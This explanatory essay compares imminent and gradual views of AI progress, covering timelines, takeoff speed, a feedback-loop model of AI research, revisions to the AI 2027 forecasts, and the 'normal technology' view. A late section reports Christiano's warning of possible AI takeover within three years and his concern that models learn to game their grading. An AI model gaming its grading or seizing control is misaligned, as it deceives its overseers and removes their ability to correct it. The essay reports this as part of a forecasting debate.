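# How researchers' framings of AI progress differ and how they affect safety planning

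## What a claim about the pace of AI progress contains

Researchers disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) is improving, and more sharply about where the improvement leads. Two positions dominate the debate. On the imminent view, AI far beyond human ability will probably arrive within a few years, mainly because AI systems will take over AI research and build better AI systems, a loop called recursive self-improvement. On the gradual view, AI's effects will unfold over decades, because real-world testing, adoption and institutions limit the pace. A laboratory that expects superhuman AI in two years has reason to plan for safety differently from one that expects forty years of adjustment.

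Most public statements of either view are framings, which are short descriptions of where AI stands and where it is heading, such as "AI is a normal technology" or "superintelligence is near". A framing usually includes a historical comparison, for example to electricity or the Industrial Revolution. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the disagreement about AI's future depends more on beliefs about how technology changes history than on the technology itself.

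A forecast is narrower, with a milestone, a date, a probability and often a condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will more likely than not arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AIs. Anyone can more or less check that forecast in January 2028, unlike the claim that "superintelligence is near", which has no date to check it against.

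Researchers can change their forecasts without changing their framing, though people easily mistake a framing for a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made the imminent view famous with their scenario *AI 2027*, but later added a note that 2027 was only their single most likely year and that their medians were later. A median here is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Three members of the group gave medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 at publication. By November 2025 those had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk that they wrote with their best-known critics. A year later the group was moving its dates earlier again, having kept the same framing throughout.

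### The questions inside a slogan

The labels "imminent" and "gradual" each combine several claims. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the imminent view into claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society, and notes that each combines a direction, a speed and a scale. Someone can accept that AI will eventually do AI research but doubt that this will happen by 2028. Morris (2026), in *VET*, similarly divides speed into how fast the technology improves, how fast people adopt it, and how fast it has an effect.

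Safety planning requires separate answers to at least five questions: when strong AGI will arrive, how long takeoff will last, whether AI's abilities will jump or climb smoothly, how fast AI will diffuse, and how far its abilities can rise.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the date depends heavily on the level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later. It adds that even rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

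Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common milestone and one of the vaguest. Strong AGI is a stricter version: AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do on a computer, including learning and adapting to new work. The joint essay in Asterisk uses the phrase "humans in the cloud" for this. The distinction matters because people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a weaker version in mind, as Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*.

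Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The words "fast" and "slow" have changed meaning in discussions of takeoff. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological change. Many people who now speak of a "slow" takeoff mean one that takes a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

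Researchers also measure the pace of AI progress between different start and end points. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures how long it takes for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate to rise from 20% to 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A set of slides on the same approach, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguishes the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which its impact on the world grows. Cotra prefers to look at physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields like batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. An answer of one or two means essentially no takeoff, and an answer in the hundreds means a very fast one.

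Continuity is a separate matter. Progress is continuous if ability makes no large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow steadily. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If a score had been rising five points a year and one new system raised it by fifty, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Such jumps are rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that AI will be an exception, though it treats the question as open.

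But continuity limits only the size of the steps, not how quickly they follow one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects disaster from superintelligence, gives a good example in his written debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was indeed a pile that was almost critical, but it existed only one hour earlier.

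Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old lags will hold. They also point out that a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right, since an ability can exist for years before it has large economic effects.

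The last part of a claim about pace is the ceiling, or how much AI could eventually do. *AI 2027* treats nanofactories and Dyson swarms, which are fleets of solar collectors around a star, as serious possibilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. If it is right about the ceiling, the length of takeoff hardly matters, because AI would gain much less capability during it.

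### What "slow takeoff" means

The best-known attempt to define "slow" takeoff precisely is an economic test that Christiano proposed in 2018 and AI Impacts reproduces. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would have nearly as large an effect, so the world should be changing dramatically before the most powerful systems appear.

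A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be much faster than today's growth. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. To double in four years, it must grow by 19% a year, about six times today's rate, and growth would then speed up further. A slow takeoff would also follow the usual historical pattern, in which output doubles over a longer period before it doubles over a much shorter one. AI Impacts finds only two exceptions, both before 3000 BC, in which output seems to have doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long.

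In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the blogger Raemon complains that people hear "slow" and infer that there is plenty of time. Raemon worries in particular about policymakers, who meet the term without its history, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A smooth takeoff could easily finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because each generation of AI already helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end.

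The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* raises another difficulty with measuring takeoff by output. AI can improve at a steady rate but remain too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output until late. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for 1% of output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Starting from 100, total output over the next four years is 106, 121, 172 and 367. It more than doubles in the fourth year, and no complete four-year doubling comes first, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew by the same factor each year. Yudkowsky expects something more extreme, that growth will stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, in which case output would give no warning. Christiano's test is precise and useful, but it measures economic effects, so someone who wants to know whether AI itself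 is improving smoothly needs other evidence.

### Three people who agree about 2030

Suppose that Ruth, Omar and Petra all expect strong AGI in 2030, so they have the same timeline. Their different views on what happens next come from the range that Cotra describes, with some details added.

Ruth expects a fast takeoff. She thinks that once AI has fully automated AI research, each improvement will speed up the next, leading to superintelligence within months. During those months the physical world will look much the same, because all the change will be in software. Technologies that would have taken human scientists centuries to develop will then arrive within months or even days. She expects all of this to be over by 2032. She can say very little about 2040, except that whoever or whatever controlled those systems in 2031 will have had nine years to shape the world.

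Omar also believes in the feedback loop, but thinks software alone cannot drive it. AI must first automate the whole physical chain behind AI, from chip factories to power supply, and that takes years. He expects a building boom in 2032. If world output doubles steadily between 2030 and 2034, by 2032 it is already 41% larger than in 2030, and everybody has noticed. Even if growth stayed at 19% a year, output in 2040 would be more than five times its 2030 level. Omar expects growth to keep accelerating, so the world he predicts for 2040 is nearly as strange as Ruth's. Unlike her scenario, his gives people several years to see the change happening and respond.

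Petra expects slow diffusion and nothing worth calling a takeoff, and most economists agree with her. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked 69 of them to imagine that by 2030 AI could run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They gave this a 14% chance. In that scenario, their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year. They cited the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, the tasks where human labor remains the bottleneck, and the time it takes to build a power plant. In Petra's scenario, strong AGI exists in 2032, but most firms are still working out how to use it. If the American economy grows by 3.5% a year from 2030, it will be 41% larger by 2040. Omar expects the whole world economy to gain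 that much by 2032. In the survey's scenario, the economists also expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050.

Petra has the hardest case to make. The economists were themselves very unsure, and their typical range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%. Narayanan and Kapoor's framing sounds like hers, but they don't support her view. In the Asterisk essay they agree that if strong AGI did arrive and come into use within the decade, things "would not be normal at all". An AI worker that learns new tasks as well as the best humans would also be better at moving to new tasks when old ones disappear, which removes one of the usual brakes. They disagree with the *AI 2027* team about whether strong AGI will come out of a laboratory by 2030. They think it will not, because building it requires long feedback from the real world. So anyone who holds Petra's combination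 of views either has an argument that diffusion stays slow even for strong AGI, or is using "AGI" for something weaker.

### Why the labels cross

Real people combine views in ways the two slogans would not suggest. *AI 2027*, which most readers would put at the "sudden" end, forecasts continuous progress that accelerates steeply once AI automates AI research. Cotra makes the broader claim that, on the fast-takeoff view in general, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly. So a developer who reports a smooth climb with no decisive moment has not yet contradicted Ruth.

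Some people associated with gradual views of AI progress also expect AGI soon. Cotra thinks that many people who worry little about extinction now combine very short timelines to AGI with very long timelines to any change in the real world. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that early AGI could be safer, because a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon and a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. Christiano, who defined "slow takeoff", is perhaps the clearest example. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause.

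### What planners need the answers for

Safety planning here means deciding what research to do on keeping AI systems under control, what rules a model must satisfy before release, and whether to slow development down. These decisions do not all depend on the same question.

Research priorities depend heavily on takeoff speed. If Ruth is right, the technical work has to be finished before 2030, because there will be no time afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues, conversely, that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should try to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies as the technology arrives.

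Rules for releasing models can work without an agreed definition of AGI. A model may be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology well before it meets anyone's definition of AGI, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind base their safety frameworks on particular dangerous abilities. Ruth and Petra could agree to the same rule about a model that helps to make a pathogen.

Cotra and Petra could not easily agree about slowing AI progress. Cotra thinks the value of a slowdown depends on takeoff, and that it is clearly worthwhile if it would give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to face that of 2200. Petra doesn't expect progress that fast, so she thinks a slowdown would mostly postpone some growth. Exercises with policy experts suggest that such differences affect the advice they give. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames run by the research organization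 RAND in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

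## The argument that superintelligence is near

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The passage, which Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, contains most of the argument that superintelligence is near, except for the predicted dates.

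Williams divides the modern version of the argument into three claims, each depending on the one before: AI research automates itself within a few years, the faster progress quickly produces superintelligence, and superintelligence transforms the world very soon after it arrives. Moderate doubts about each claim therefore combine into greater doubt about the whole view. Someone who assigns a 70% probability to self-improvement, 70% to superintelligence given self-improvement, and 70% to rapid transformation given superintelligence should assign only 34% to all three happening. Williams doubts the speed and the scale but knows of no conclusive argument against them.

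### AI takes over AI research

AI research may well be among the first kinds of skilled work that AI automates. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, and they can often measure success with a number. The companies that build AI also know this work better than any other and have the most to gain from automating it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives these reasons and reports how far automation has gone. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The supervision figure matters more here, because writing code is only one part of research. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced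 people finish in hours or days.

Slow adoption, which is central to the gradual view, is a weak objection at this step because the feedback loop in AI research does not depend on hospitals or banks adopting AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that AI companies face little regulation, are very good at using AI, and already use their newest models in their own research.

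Full automation would also give a company far more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word), and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That works out to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also doesn't cover how much progress 20 million AI researchers would make if they all needed the same computers and kept having the same ideas.

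### A model of the feedback loop

To answer that, researchers have borrowed a model from the economics of innovation, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) did in arguing that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work a given amount of hardware can do with it, and let E be research effort. Then

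growth rate of S = c · E^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress, and λ is below 1. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find: the higher it is, the more each improvement slows the next one down.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

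Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of S takes 12 months. If r is 1.5, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the second takes about 8.5 months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and the second takes about 14.8 months.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
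| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 6.0 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 22.4 months |
| Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 30 years |

AI improves AI in every column, so that feedback loop alone does not determine whether there will be an intelligence explosion. A fairly small difference in r determines whether a thousandfold improvement takes about three years or thirty.

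With r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months in total, so the model predicts infinitely good software by then. Probably nobody in the field believes this. Ord traces the infinity to the assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, AI must design, train and deploy each new system before that system can contribute, which takes what Ord calls the generation time. Unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, and S stays finite however large each improvement is.

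This matters well before growth would become infinite, because the ninth doubling in the example would have to take about three weeks, and Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can now take three months or more. Developers could partly avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. Ord shows that growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor, so the imminent view does not depend on growth becoming infinite.

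### Whether the returns are high enough

The most widely used estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with that of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1, while the intervals for the other two fields extended down to 0.73 and 0.38.

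Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, and recent data suggest that software improvements double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from thousands of researchers to millions.

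A λ of 1.40 is strange, however. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while the theory behind the model normally assumes that λ is at most 1. But the result depends mainly on r staying above 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same only lengthens the wait for a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23.

The data can't establish that. Paper counts for one field leave out ideas that came from another. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique that came largely from computer vision. Computing power also grew very quickly over the period, and some software improvements help mainly at large scale, so r could be lower if computing power stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill tried another method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget since 2022. Their figures imply an r of about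 0.96, just under the threshold.

The most serious objection is that AI research needs computing power for experiments. If a company added a million researchers but no chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the input to AI research. On a standard assumption about how labor and equipment combine, holding the number of chips fixed would cut r to a third of its value. Its range would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

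*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more cleverly, an explosion from software alone looks possible. If the two are poor substitutes, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data point to such a limit if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody yet knows whether they must. Small experiments already predict some results at large scale, and AI might improve those predictions. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same factor. The objection applies only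 to an explosion with fixed hardware, so it doesn't rule out Omar's slower takeoff, in which AI also automates the building of chips and power plants.

Davidson, who published one of the earlier models of takeoff in 2023, replied to the objection in *Updates from METR report* (November 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Davidson reasons that if extra AI labor has already doubled the pace without causing a shortage of computing power, the strongest versions of the objection must be wrong. He thinks the shortage may appear later, and describes an intelligence explosion as "far from inevitable".

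His reply assumes that labor caused the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers unusually large amounts of computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to do this, and METR did not rule it out. If Tadepalli is right, the speed-up is much weaker evidence of what AI labor can do when chips are scarce. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this more directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover. Until someone does, the case that AI speeds up AI research is much stronger than the case that r is above 1 with fixed hardware.

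### From better AI research to superintelligence

A large r would not by itself produce anything smarter than today's best researchers. The model mostly describes AI becoming cheaper and more numerous, which Ord says "labour explosion" would describe more precisely. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinite copies of GPT-2, a barely coherent language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

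People who hold the imminent view can reply that companies will spend part of the new research effort on making AI more capable, and will do so whenever that pays better than making it cheaper. Ord therefore treats the efficiency model as something of a lower limit. Greater ability might also be worth more than the model allows, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

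Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "far more intelligent than humans" has a clear meaning, because intelligence is not a single scale. The AI Futures Project replies that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. It seems right that large differences can be obvious even when small ones are hard to define, but this doesn't establish whether AI can become far more intelligent than humans, or how soon.

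A harder problem is that AI research is unusually easy for AI to practice. An AI can change a training method, run it and see within hours whether the score went up, whereas feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. Tadepalli notes that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually expect the delay to come between an AI that is superhuman at AI research and one that beats experts at everything else. The faster progress at Anthropic is in AI research, so on this view it should not change their minds.

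The AI Futures Project thinks the delay would be short because AI can learn to learn from less data. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so driving doesn't inherently take decades to learn. If the difference comes from how efficiently humans learn, closing it is an AI research problem that millions of AI researchers could work on. This is a good argument, but it assumes that they would solve the problem within the same few years. The main question for the gradual view is whether the real world sets firmer limits on the speed of progress.

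### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the most detailed defense of Williams's last claim, that the world would change soon after superintelligence arrives. They think advanced AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

Their argument rests on two growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast, because several trends multiply. When they wrote, the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training contributed another factor of roughly three. Together, these trends were equivalent to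 increasing training computation more than thirtyfold a year.

AI's contribution can therefore look negligible until shortly before it dominates. Suppose that human researchers do 100 units of work a year, growing by 4% annually, and that AI that can fully replace them does 1 unit, growing tenfold annually. Over the next three years, total effort goes from 101 to 114, then 208, then 1,112. A planner who looked only at the first year would see research effort grow by 13% and have little idea that it would grow more than fivefold in the third.

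More research effort speeds up some fields more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Their claim also depends on AI that can replace human researchers, because if AI still needed a human for every project, the number of humans would limit progress.

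They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast to show what such a decade might feel like. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

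Human thinking and political institutions would not speed up as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even a much weaker acceleration would be a problem for governments. If a century of progress took thirty years, a law that takes three years to pass would arrive after the equivalent of ten years of technological change at today's pace.

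### How *AI 2027* set its dates

The argument so far describes a mechanism, but showing that superintelligence is near also requires a date for when that mechanism starts. *AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to give one. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trends, wargames, expert comments and experience of working at OpenAI. They later added a second ending, in which the companies slow down, because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome.

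In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland discusses the two parts of the forecast behind the story. The first estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder. It relies largely on time horizons, meaning the length of tasks an AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The team extended the trend in time horizons, allowing for the possibility that it would steepen and that AI would speed up research before becoming superhuman at coding.

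The second part is an estimate of how long it takes to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. It starts with the number of years human researchers would need for each step without AI, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds them up. If a step would take humans five years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes one year, and the resulting AI speeds up the next step even more. In the scenario, the whole process happens during 2027.

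Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario. Alexander suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four-fifths of the futures the team considered likely would unfold more slowly.

By November 2025 the team's medians had moved two to four years later. The main reason appears in the forecasting model the group published the next month, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Events seemed to support the change. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found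 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. By July 2026 newer data had raised this figure to about 75%.

The forecast dates had already started moving earlier by then. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Measurements of new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, which led Kokotajlo to estimate that these were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and now thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take humans one year, rather than three, with 80% reliability. This second change was mostly a matter of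 judgment.

The time-horizon requirement had always been a weakness, because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, corresponds to fully automated coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Its forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

The group changed its forecast dates sharply after the METR report. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The inferred speed-up was the biggest reason they now forecast superhuman AI researchers in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

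In 2025 the forecasters moved to later dates, largely because they lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. In November 2026 they moved to earlier dates, largely because of evidence that this speedup was already high. A mistake in measuring the speedup would therefore change their dates a lot.

The group checked the new date by several methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the third quarter of 2027 for superhuman AI researchers. Extending Anthropic's own figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also could not establish why their earlier model had been so wrong, and they published quickly, warning that the new modeling might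 contain errors.

Tadepalli cites Google DeepMind's recent recovery as a reason for caution. If a company's own AI were now the main driver of its progress, a company with weaker internal models should fall further behind, yet DeepMind's public models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This is some evidence against a runaway lead, although DeepMind may have caught up by other means.

People who predicted fast progress have a good record of forecasting what AI can do. Williams mentions a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved this in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026 also proved surprisingly accurate. These successes are some evidence for his group's forecasts of AI ability, but much weaker evidence about what happens after AI passes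 human researchers, where there is no record to check.

### Christiano and Hinton in Toronto

The mood also changed outside professional forecasting in November. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

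Christiano's warning includes a forecast of how fast AI will improve and a separate claim about whether people can control it. AI could improve as quickly as he expects and still do what people want, if researchers found a reliable way to train it. AI that games its grading would be a problem even if progress were slow, though people would have longer to notice and correct it.

Christiano's change of mind matters because he helped develop the methods that companies use to train AI from human feedback, and because he had long argued that dramatic changes would come before the most powerful systems. But it is not fully independent evidence. Mowshowitz presents Christiano's new predictions and the AI Futures Project's new dates as two prominent reactions to the same METR report, so an error in that report would weaken both. Hinton has also co-authored a more cautious paper with Chan and others.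 They call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, but ask governments to prepare for one anyway because it may be too late to act once it begins.

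## The argument that AI will change the world gradually

The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think that most of AI's benefits and harms come once people put it to use, and that this takes decades.

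"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The phrase is a description, a prediction and a prescription. The paper describes today's AI as a tool and argues that comparing it to a new species or a humanlike mind misleads people about its effects. It predicts that AI will remain a tool under human control for the foreseeable future. It recommends treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, without drastic policies and without waiting for a scientific breakthrough in controlling it.

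Narayanan and Kapoor call this a worldview and offer it as their idea of the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. Someone who thought it 70% likely to be right could still want drastic protection against the 30% chance that it is wrong, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument against drastic measures.

### Methods, applications and adoption

In their account, an advance in AI reaches the economy in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies use it to build applications, and people and firms then adopt these and reorganize their work around them. Narayanan gives an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. In his example, language models lead to AI code editors, individuals start using these to make simple apps for themselves, and this eventually leads to extreme personalization.

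Methods can improve quickly, even suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor see limits on this progress too. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but new ideas may not arrive twice as fast. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades, and they may now be neglecting alternatives to the transformer in the same way. This is the weakest part of the argument, since METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against it.

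Applications develop more slowly because developers have to learn what goes wrong in real use. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but over two decades, because developers could not safely test unreliable cars on public roads at a large scale. Organizations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry and sometimes in each firm. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reason.

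Adoption is slower still. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Caution adds further delay where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

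### Capability and reliability

The "capability-reliability gap", as Narayanan and Kapoor call it, delays many applications. An AI may be able to do every part of a job and still not do the whole job dependably. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the AI must get every step right, and its mistakes are independent. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it completes the task about 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%.

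| Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 95% |

An assistant that books trips with 82% reliability would get more than one trip in six wrong, which few customers would tolerate. To reach 99%, it would have to cut its mistakes from one in 100 steps to one in 2,000. So an AI can look nearly finished in a demonstration and still need years of work.

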